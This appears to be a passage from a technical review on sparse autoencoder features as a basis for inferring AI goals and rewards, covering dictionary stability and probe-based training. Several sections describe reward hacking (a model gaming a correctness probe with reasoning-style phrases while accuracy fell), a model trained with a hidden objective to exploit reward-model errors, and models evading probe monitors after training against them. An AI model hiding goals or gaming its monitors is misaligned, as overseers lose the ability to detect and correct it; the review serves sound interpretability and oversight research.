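A fixed dictionary makes it easy to compare versions of a model, but it can hide new concepts. Suppose the dictionary contains two directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and training creates a new concept along (0.7, 0.7, 0). The SAE can reconstruct the new activations perfectly by combining the old features, so the investigator would report that training had strengthened two familiar features. If the new concept instead lies along (0, 0, 1), both features are zero and the concept appears only in the reconstruction error.

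Du and colleagues reduce this risk by including every version in the SAE's training data. But a concept that appears only in the last version would be present in about a thirteenth of the data, so the SAE might not learn a feature for it. They also trained the SAE on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could miss concepts that become active only while the model works on a solution.

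Such concepts could lie in the variation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which was 52% in the original model's activations and 54% in the final version's. The small increase suggests that training did not create a large new component at the end of the prompt, but a goal that matters in only a few situations need not produce a large component. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark for testing whether reinforcement learning creates new features, but report no results from it.

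### Finding a goal that researchers had hidden

Researchers can test these methods more directly by training a goal into a model and asking other people to find it. Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), teaching a language model about errors that reward models make and then training it to exploit some of them. The model came to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things that training had never rewarded.

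Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, prompts designed to expose unusual behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

The exercise shows that SAEs can contribute to finding a goal, but not that they were necessary. The training data included documents about the errors of reward models, so a team could get a strong hint by reading them. An investigator might not have such documents for a goal that emerged by accident. As with the cheese conversations, people also chose the objective in advance, and it is easy to state in English.

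### Good reasoning or finished answers?

A feature that separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones may reflect something much simpler than their quality. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* gives an example. The researchers trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems, hoping to find features of good reasoning.

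They measured the separation with a silhouette score. For each attempt, let a be its average distance to the other attempts in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. The attempt's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the silhouette score is the average over all attempts. An attempt with a = 1 and b = 5 scores 0.8. An average near 0 means the groups overlap.

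| Features used | SAE trained on the reasoning attempts | General SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Features chosen because they differ between the groups | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The 0.79 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers measured it on the same attempts they had used to choose the features. Neither SAE separated the groups with its whole dictionary. No feature in the general SAE met the selection standard, so the researchers used the 50 that differed most between the groups.

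The researchers then checked what else distinguished the two groups. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward attempts and 453 for low-reward attempts. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of high-reward attempts and 69% of low-reward attempts. A classifier using only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was closed reached an AUC of 0.70, and one that counted words and phrases reached 0.83. They concluded that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution was complete.

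That conclusion may be slightly too specific. The estimate of 0.70 is uncertain by about 0.20. The word-counting classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed the phrases that mark an answer, so some other difference in wording must also separate the groups. Either way, simple properties of the text predict the reward well, so the SAE result is not evidence that the features track sound reasoning. Comparing the SAFER results with those of a word-counting classifier would make them easier to interpret.

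### A score, a behavior and a goal

These studies support three kinds of claim. The first describes a score and should reproduce a reward model's outputs or annotators' choices. The second predicts what a language model will do in a new situation. The third identifies a model's goal, which requires more because the same goal should explain the model's choices when its abilities, beliefs or available options change.

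| Study | Score or preferences | Behavior of a language model | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (SARM) | Exact, but only for a reward model built this way | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shi and colleagues (SAFER) | Finds influential pairs, but does not reproduce the score | Not tested | Not tested |
| Movva and colleagues | About two-thirds of the predictable preferences | Not tested | Not tested |
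| Du and colleagues | Not tested | Reproduces a change in formatting | Not identified |
| *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders* | Separates high from low rewards, mostly by completeness | Not tested | Not tested |
| Anthropic's audit | Not tested | Teams found unusual behavior | Found, with SAEs as one of several methods |

Success in one column does not imply success in the next. Even with an exact description of a reward model, we would know only what developers rewarded. An investigator could also predict that a model will use a certain format without knowing whether its goal concerns the format, the score or the person asking. The effects of training a model directly on feature-based rewards are a separate problem.

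### Labels put the human vocabulary back

Most of these studies ask a language model to describe each feature in a short English phrase, which reintroduces the human concepts that taking features from the network was supposed to avoid. As with the "sentiment neuron", readers will probably assume that the label names the network's own concept, even when it names only the nearest human one.

SAFER's highest-ranked feature has a misleading label. GPT-4o described the feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet its contrast score is +0.59, so it is much more active in the preferred answers, which are usually the safer ones. Someone who read only the label would expect the feature to count against an answer. The feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals that name the harm.

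Labels can also determine which features an investigator sees. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings to remove features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers but have no apparent connection to safety. That makes sense for sorting safety data, but an auditor would want to know if a reward model relied on such a feature. In a sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same safety rating more than 80% of the time. This shows that they agree on what sounds relevant to safety, but not that the descriptions they rated are accurate.

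Movva and colleagues test each description by having a second language model judge which answer in each of 300 new pairs fits it better, then comparing those judgments with the feature's real activations. They keep the description if the correlation is statistically significant. This check can catch a description that is entirely wrong, but the standard is low. Even with a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough, and a description that weak accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and looking at examples across a feature's whole range.

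### A test of whether a description is complete

A description is incomplete if it doesn't distinguish between two answers to the same prompt that receive different scores. An investigator can search for such pairs. Someone who sees only the labels and weights would rate how strongly each labeled feature is present in an answer, and a program would add up the ratings to predict the score. A second program would then rewrite answers, trying to change the real score as much as possible without changing the ratings.

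SARM would be a good place to start. Its features determine its score exactly, so any discrepancy must come from the labels or from careless ratings. For instance, the feature labeled "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight and responds to an offer to answer further questions. Adding that offer to the end of a recipe might raise the real score, but a reader looking for ethical considerations would see no difference. For an ordinary reward model, the investigator would run the search twice, once with the features' actual activations and once with their labels, to learn whether the discrepancy comes from the SAE's dictionary or from the labels. A different SAE might produce a different list, which would have to be tested the same way.

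For a language model, people and programs with full access to the network would search for pairs of situations that the description treats as the same but in which the model behaves differently. Some of these situations would have moved rewards, false beliefs and new options. If a long search finds no pair with more than a negligible difference in behavior, the description is complete for the range of situations searched.

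## Are dictionary-learned features stable enough to serve as a reward basis?

Training a second sparse autoencoder on the same activations usually produces a different dictionary. Some differences preserve every candidate reward, but others remove the correct one from the candidates.

### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique (it has no alternative versions), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its features cannot be broken down into smaller ones).

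Completeness matters most for inferring rewards, because no amount of data can raise the probability of a goal that the features cannot express. But the dictionary doesn't have to cover everything the network represents. If an agent collects keys, for example, a dictionary that misses some background detail could still be good enough.

Features only need to be atomic enough to capture the distinctions in the agent's goal. A feature for keys of any color, for example, cannot describe the goal of an agent that wants only blue keys. Finer features can still express the goal, but they need more weights. Uniqueness is harder to judge, because an investigator can infer different goals from two dictionaries that express exactly the same rewards.

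### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested completeness with SAE stitching. They added a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. If the smaller SAE then reconstructed the activations better, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they called it novel. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and was now counting it twice, so they could replace its corresponding features with the new one.

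Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classified features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They treated a feature as novel if its similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 of them (43%) had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29 on inputs where the "make sure" feature was active and 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE also did worse on the "make sure" inputs, but the gap was only half as big.

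Leask and colleagues increased the dictionary size in steps, up to 12,288 features. Adding the novel features and swapping the others both reduced the error on average. Larger dictionaries therefore contain information that smaller ones miss, and an agent's goal could depend on that information.

Some features of the larger SAEs each resembled several features of a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for each object. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active for each object. The sparsity penalty favors the nine features even though they contain no additional information.

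Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's feature directions. It rebuilt 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304 parts, using about four parts for each. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time (chance is 20%).

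The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and these breakdowns don't show that the network itself builds "Einstein" from "scientist" and "German". But they are good evidence against the hope that a large enough SAE will arrive at indivisible features.

Which dictionary size is better depends on the goal. If an agent values blue objects of any shape, the reward needs one weight with the six features and three with the nine features. If the agent values only blue squares, the reward needs one weight with the nine features, but the six features cannot express the goal because any weight on "blue" also rewards blue circles.

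### The same data with a different seed

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs trained on identical data in the same order, with only their random starting weights different. They paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity, first using encoder directions and then, separately, decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

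By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another SAE responded to short groups of characters inside words. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also lower for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features for each input, than for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activations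 and should not be read as a list of the features the network uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results from a larger experiment. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These percentages are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because they rest on a looser standard, which compared only decoder directions. Removing many unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-word predictions, while removing far fewer stable ones did much more damage.

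The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, so each SAE learned a different one. The researchers don't claim that this explains all instability.

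Their results suggest that most of what an SAE learns does not depend on the random seed. However, the average effect on text prediction is weak evidence about an agent's goals, because a rarely active feature could still determine what the agent does in the few situations where it matters.

### Features that stay silent

A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that match its label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, using the simple task of identifying a word's first letter.

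In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several narrower features. One SAE had separate features for words starting with "l" and words starting with "L". Splitting is fairly harmless, since an investigator who notices both features can give them the same weight.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature for words starting with "S" that worked well on most such words but did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" carried the first-letter information instead. This feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but it was about five times as active. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" feature, ablating that feature no longer had much effect on whether Gemma named the right first letter.

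Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. The word "short" always starts with "S", so an accurate description would need two active features, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". The SAE gets the same reconstruction with one active feature by building "starts with S" into the "short" feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

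Suppose the same thing happens in an agent that collects keys, and the "key" feature does not activate on blue keys because a "blue key" feature has absorbed it. An investigator who gives a positive weight to "key" alone would wrongly predict that the agent ignores blue keys. Looking at examples that activate the feature would not reveal the label's error, because all of them would be keys.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a way to detect when a feature fails to activate on relevant text. They showed a language model passages that activate a feature, asked for similar passages, and measured the feature's sensitivity, meaning how often it activated on the new ones. Among 1,347 features that scored well for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the passages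 that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating passages, so the new passages were mostly fair tests. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, which is a drawback of choosing a larger dictionary to avoid missing concepts.

### Whether standard tests can find a bad dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give reasons to doubt the strategy of training several SAEs and keeping the one with the best test scores. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

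They then trained SAEs on real language-model activations while restricting some of their parts to random values. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing what the model says about a fact without changing related facts.

The closest matches mostly came from SAEs whose decoder directions could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. This constraint still allows considerable learning, because a direction that meets it can have a similarity of 0.6 to one at right angles to its starting point. When these directions were fixed, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

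In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six measures from SAEBench, the usual test suite for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Scores on two of them could fall as an SAE trained for longer, which suggests that they measure something other than quality. He also trained four similar variants of one design with three seeds each. On several measures, the best-scoring variant was different for each seed. The most reliable measure tests whether a few features can identify a concept across 113 datasets, but even it separated similar variants poorly.

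A feature's stability across seeds may be more informative than how convincingly it can be described. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features could still be described convincingly, but few recurred across seeds.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers have been adding measures without first deciding what SAE features are for. They propose that the features should be "atomic interpretable units" that people can use to explain a model's behavior. They derive five requirements from this purpose: features should not duplicate one another, should cover the relevant concepts, should each represent one concept, should all be in use, and should be active only a few at a time.

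Inferring a goal has a different purpose, which changes how much each requirement matters. If two features are always active together at the same strength, one is redundant, but every reward can still be expressed. A missing concept is much worse, because rewards that depend on it may not be expressible.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. They gave a language model a description of a feature and asked it to rank three passages by how strongly they would activate the feature. The model ranked all three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The difference is small, but the features with the lower score are the ones an investigator would use most.

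They also describe "feature sharding", in which several features write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In one SAE, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Adding either direction to the model's activations had much the same effect on its output. If "color" were sharded like this, a reward for color would need a weight on every shard. An investigator who had seen the agent in only one context would have no evidence for the weights on the other shards.

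### The same reward with different weights

We can now work out which of these differences affect an inferred goal. Let φ be the list of n feature values from one dictionary, and suppose that a second dictionary has the features φ′ = Aφ, where A is an invertible n × n matrix. Then

R = wᵀφ = wᵀA⁻¹φ′ = (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀφ′

If an invertible matrix A maps the first dictionary's features to the second's, the weights w′ = A⁻ᵀw give every state the same reward in the second dictionary as w does in the first, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The two versions fit all behavior equally well and make the same predictions, so a dictionary does not have to be unique to represent the agent's goal.

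Using the Laplace prior to choose among the possible weights can make the same reward probable in one dictionary and improbable in the other, because the prior depends on Σ|wᵢ|, which usually differs from Σ|w′ᵢ|.

Suppose an agent has only had the chance to collect blue keys, and its behavior implies that a blue key is worth 4. It might want any key or only blue ones. The table compares these two goals in three dictionaries, using the simplest form of the Laplace prior.

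| Features in the dictionary | Weights if it wants any key | Weights if it wants only blue keys | Probability that it wants any key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue key, red key | 4 and 4 | 4 and 0 | 1.8% |
| Key, blue key | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 50% |
| Key, red key | 4 and 0 | 4 and −4 | 98.2% |

Because "key" is the sum of "blue key" and "red key", an invertible matrix relates each dictionary to the others, so they can all express exactly the same rewards. Yet from the same data, the investigator concludes with one dictionary that the agent almost certainly wants only blue keys, and with another that it almost certainly wants any key.

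Observing the agent with red keys would settle the question. Suppose it chooses between taking a red key and doing nothing, under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If it wants any key, it takes the red one 98.2% of the time, and if it wants only blue keys, it takes the red one half the time. Seeing it take the red key six times in a row would cancel the higher prior probability of "only blue keys" under the first dictionary. The prior therefore matters mainly in situations the investigator has not observed, which are also where a prediction would be most useful.

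If the investigator translated the prior along with the weights, all three dictionaries would give the same answer. But someone would first have to choose which dictionary to use when judging how simple a goal is, and that again requires a preferred set of features.

A dictionary with a single "key" feature has a more serious problem, because no invertible matrix connects it to the other three. It can express "any key" with one weight, but it cannot express "only blue keys". If the agent wants only blue keys, the investigator can at best find the closest reward that the dictionary can express, which will still be wrong. The same thing happened in the corridor example, where "coin" was the only feature on the list.

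### Why two encoders may not express the same rewards

The derivation assumes that one dictionary's features are weighted sums of the other's. SAE features may not meet this assumption, because the encoder sets negative readings to zero. Suppose an activation x can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. One SAE has the feature max(0, x), with values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Another has max(0, x − 1), with values 0, 0, 1 and 2. No weight and added constant can reproduce the first feature from the second, because the second is 0 both when x is 0 and when x is 1. Other features in a large dictionary might supply the missing information, but nothing guarantees this.

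The reward depends only on how active each feature is, but many stability studies compare features' decoder directions. Two of Zhang and Wang's shards have nearly identical decoder directions, yet they count as different features for inferring a reward.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether removing matched features has similar effects on a network's output. Li trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different seeds on the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP. He removed a feature from a network's activations, separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when the second SAE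 had random decoder directions, or when Li kept the decoder directions identical but shuffled the encoders.

A formula from the same paper shows why similar directions are not enough. When one feature replaces another, the relative squared error in what they add to the activations is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the features' activations across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li's limit for the error is 0.25. If the directions are almost the same (c = 0.96) and the strengths are equal, but ρ is only 0.7, the error is 0.66. If c is 0.7, the usual threshold for calling two features the same, the error can never fall below 0.51, even with perfectly matched activations. Many features that count as "shared" would therefore fail this stricter test.

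### How an investigator could respond

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. To infer rewards, an investigator could keep the dictionary whose rewards best predict held-out behavior. This test would rule out the single "key" feature if the held-out levels included red keys. It would not help the investigator choose among the three dictionaries in the table, which fit equally well until a red key appears.

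Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that researchers should prioritize consistency across runs when training SAEs. They cite a theorem about activations that combine at most k features. If different combinations of k features always produce different activations, two dictionaries that perfectly reconstruct suitable data can differ only in the order and scale of their features. In a test with 16 artificial features, TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

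On language-model activations, two TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.80. This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's results than it seems to, because the average would be the same if 70% of features matched at 0.97 and the rest at 0.40. Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they explained less of the variation in the activations (83%) than TopK SAEs with similar sparsity (89%). Features can also be consistent across seeds and still be wrong, because absorption improves the training loss whatever the seed. For example, every run could learn a "key" feature that ignores blue keys.

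An investigator could also use many dictionaries. Averaging the three results in the table gives a 50% probability that the agent wants any key, which is reasonable because the data contain no red keys. Pooling the features has a similar effect. If "key", "blue key" and "red key" are all available, each goal needs a single weight of 4, so both goals have the same prior probability.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from SAEs trained with different seeds, kept the ones that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than the originals and reconstructed activations nearly as well. An investigator inferring an agent's goals might not want to discard the features that recur less often, though. Pooling also cannot supply a concept that every dictionary lacks.

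The least demanding response to instability is to use SAEs only to suggest hypotheses. An investigator who finds a "blue key" feature would build levels with keys of other colors and use the agent's behavior in them as evidence. Instability then does little harm, and features that don't match across seeds become more hypotheses to test. Current SAEs support this use best. But the investigator has to understand a feature well enough to design a test for it, which gives up part of the appeal of using the network's own features.

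### Comparing the goals inferred from several dictionaries

Researchers could measure how much instability matters by inferring one agent's reward many times. They would train perhaps 30 SAEs on the same layer, with ten seeds at each of three sizes, and fit reward weights for each SAE using the same fixed record of the agent's behavior and the same prior. They would then predict the agent's action probabilities in levels with moved, recolored or missing objects before running the agent there.

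The researchers should compare predictions rather than weights or labels, since different weights can express the same reward. In the key example, the three dictionaries predict that the agent will take a red key 51%, 74% and 97% of the time. To see how much of the disagreement is due to limited data, the researchers would also refit a single dictionary on different samples of the behavior. They would also test SAEs with random directions. If rewards based on these predicted behavior in the new levels equally well, the learned directions would not have improved the predictions.

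If rewards built on different dictionaries make the same correct predictions, the dictionaries are stable enough for that agent, however few features they share. If the rewards make the same wrong predictions, the dictionaries are probably missing the same information, and a flexible reward fitted to the raw activations could show whether that information was there. If the predictions differ, the investigator should run the agent in the levels where they differ most and refit all the rewards. If the predictions converge after a few rounds, the choice of dictionary only adds some experiments. If they still differ on each new set of levels, the investigator has no grounds for treating any one of the rewards as the agent's goal.

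## Do rewards built from internal features hold up when they are optimized?

An inferred reward can predict an agent's behavior well in the situations the agent usually reaches, but it may fail when developers train a new system to maximize it. Training pushes the new system toward whatever scores highly, including situations where a feature is active but the concept it is named after is absent.

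The coin feature in Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent also responded to high speed. Someone describing the original agent could mostly ignore this flaw. But a new agent rewarded for activating the feature could earn a high score by running fast, without touching a coin.

A feature that passes such a test still tracks its concept in the outputs that training favors, but the original model may not have been pursuing that concept, because a model can represent something without acting on it. If the feature fails, it doesn't track the concept in some cases, but the original agent's goal might differ from the concept in those same cases. To learn about an existing goal, an investigator should check whether a system trained on the inferred reward behaves like the original agent in new situations, whether or not the developers wanted that behavior.

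### Training a language model with probes for false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) to train the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims, or hallucinations. Their features are probes trained on labeled examples of a concept people chose in advance, whereas the SAE features in Zhang and colleagues' SARM come from a dictionary learned without labels.

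The method has five steps:

1. Gemma answers questions from LongFact++, a collection of about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the checkable claims and uses web search to judge whether each one is supported.
2. The researchers train two probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini. One locates claims in the text, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is false.
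3. When the second probe flags a claim, the model in training reconsiders it in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
4. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's grades, score the response. One scores retractions and the other scores corrections, which must also supply a specific true claim.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings of legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma gives in writing.

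During training, the reward probes run on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new model's text. The new model can therefore raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. The trained model's own answers account for only 10 of those percentage points. Inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it made its later claims more accurate, which accounts for another 35 points. The remaining 13 came from errors that the corrections and retractions resolved directly. For each flagged claim, the system sampled 32 responses and used the reward probes to choose the best one.

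Much of the improvement did not require training. The trained model had 31% fewer hallucinations without inserted corrections, and untrained Gemma did about as well with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, reports in its summary *Features as Rewards* that insertion reduced later errors by 24.9% even with the untrained model.

Still, the probes seem to have kept working through the training. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become less informative. The reward probes also chose equally good responses whether they were run on the original model's activations or the trained model's, although this comparison used a single training seed. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so a model that had learned to exploit Gemini's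 mistakes would look more accurate than it was. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

The study also shows that a model can represent a concept without fully using it. When Prasad and colleagues chose the best of 256 responses from the untrained Gemma, using the probes to choose beat using Gemma's own written ratings by nearly 15 percentage points. An investigator who found "this claim is false" in Gemma's activations would be wrong to conclude that Gemma was trying to avoid false claims.

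### A correctness probe that failed as a reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student course report, describes the opposite result in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model had to write an equation that combines a few given numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer, so the researchers always knew how well the model was really doing.

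A linear probe that read the model's activations at the end of its reasoning separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when the probe's score was the only reward in training, its average rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps, while the average score from the program that checked the solutions fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The problem was barely visible in about the first 30 steps.

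The probe had apparently learned to detect a style that often accompanied correct answers. In a second run, started from an earlier version of the model, every solution eventually contained at least three words or phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "step by step" or "therefore", compared with only 15% of solutions after ordinary training. One of the new solutions used all the right numbers but gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84, when the target was 25.

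Here too, the probe read a separate copy of the model, although the researchers replaced the copy with the latest version in each round. Separating the probe from the model being trained is therefore not enough if that model can write text that misleads the probe. Prasad and colleagues may have avoided this problem because they used a larger model, better probes, additional ratings or a copy that never changed, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

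Before this training, pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. After training, a medium-strength push along the probe's direction raised accuracy by 8 points more than a random push did, but a stronger one lowered it by 5 points more. If the gain is real, rewarding a feature can give it a causal role it did not have before, so an investigator who tested only the trained model could not assume that the feature had mattered to the original one.

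Other designs give the internal signal less influence. Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the checking program's score, so a wrong answer could receive a reward of at most 0.1, and accuracy did not collapse. *SAEPO* (2026) uses an unsupervised dictionary only to help decide how much credit each token in an answer gets.

### Choosing a robot's actions with SAE features

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a negative result for SAE features used directly as a reward. The features came from Octo-Base, a robot-control policy, and were tested in a simulator. Some features distinguished between tasks or between phases of a task, and in a small pilot they were associated with success.

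In the experiment, a program compared several candidate action sequences and carried out the one with the highest SAE reward, with no further training. This produced much higher rewards than choosing at random, but the robot did not succeed more often.

| How the robot's actions were chosen | Successes in four episodes |
|---|---|
| Unmodified Octo | 4 |
| The researchers' manual sampler | 3 |
| Highest SAE reward | 1 |
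| Highest reward from random features | 1 |
| Random choice among candidates | 1 |

Four episodes are far too few to estimate a success rate. Suppose five of the eight episodes in the first and third rows would have succeeded under either method, and chance alone decided which method got which episodes. Unmodified Octo would still have had a perfect score 7% of the time. Because Octo succeeded in all four of its episodes, no other method could have scored higher.

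Random choice did as badly as the SAE reward, so the damage may have come from the way the program switched between candidates. The result is therefore better evidence that the SAE reward failed to help than that it did harm. It may have failed to help because a feature can accompany success without showing how to achieve it. For example, a feature that is active once the robot has gripped an object might predict success but help little in choosing how to reach for it.

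The experiment tested whether the features provide useful feedback about the task. It did not infer Octo's goal from its choices, so it does not show whether a different weighting of the same features would describe that goal.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Critics expect any interpretability signal to degrade once developers train on it, a practice some people in AI safety call "the most forbidden technique". They worry that a model trained against a detector will keep the unwanted behavior in a form the detector misses. The forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* applies this objection to Goodfire's work.

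Goodfire agrees that simple versions of the idea fail. Suppose a model learns math from examples written in the style of a pirate, and the developers want it to learn only the math. They could remove the directions for pirate speech from each weight update, but the examples still reward pirate speech, so the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire proposes designing methods that don't work against what the training signal rewards. It cites its reward probe, which held up over billions of tokens of training when applied to a frozen copy of the model.

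We can see what the frozen copy changes by writing out how training raises an expected score:

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇r(y)]

Here y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the model writes it, and r(y) is the probe's score. The first term makes high-scoring answers more likely, which is the same kind of update as in Turner's argument about reward. The second term changes the activations the probe reads so that an answer the model has already written scores higher. If the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, r(y) does not depend on the weights being trained, so the second term is zero.

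Developers can also let the probe read the live model and leave out the second term. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who also work at Goodfire, point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the activations can still change, because every update alters the model that produces them. They compared these designs. When they included the second term while training a model not to exploit flaws in its tasks, the exploitation fell, but the original probe became much less reliable, although a new linear probe could still find the concept. The original probe remained largely reliable when they left the term out.

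They describe three ways a probe can stop detecting a concept. The concept can move to another direction, disappear from the layer, or take a form that no weighted sum of activations can detect. As an example of the third, suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, and a claim is false when they have the same sign. Each activation is positive half the time for both true and false claims, so no weighted sum can separate the two, but the product of the activations is +1 for every false claim and −1 for every true one. A linear reward over those activations could no longer express the concept.

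Keeping a probe fixed gives less protection if the model it reads is still learning to lower its score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that the training loss against frozen probes could fall to zero while the model still complied with harmful requests. Continuously updating the probes worked better, and newly fitted probes could still detect harmfulness afterwards. By contrast, Fel and colleagues used a fixed direction that read a frozen copy of the model, and it led to less harmful behavior than continuously updated probes at the same level of usefulness.

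Goodfire also proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. It acknowledges that the two sets may share assumptions, such as superposition, which would limit the tests' independence.

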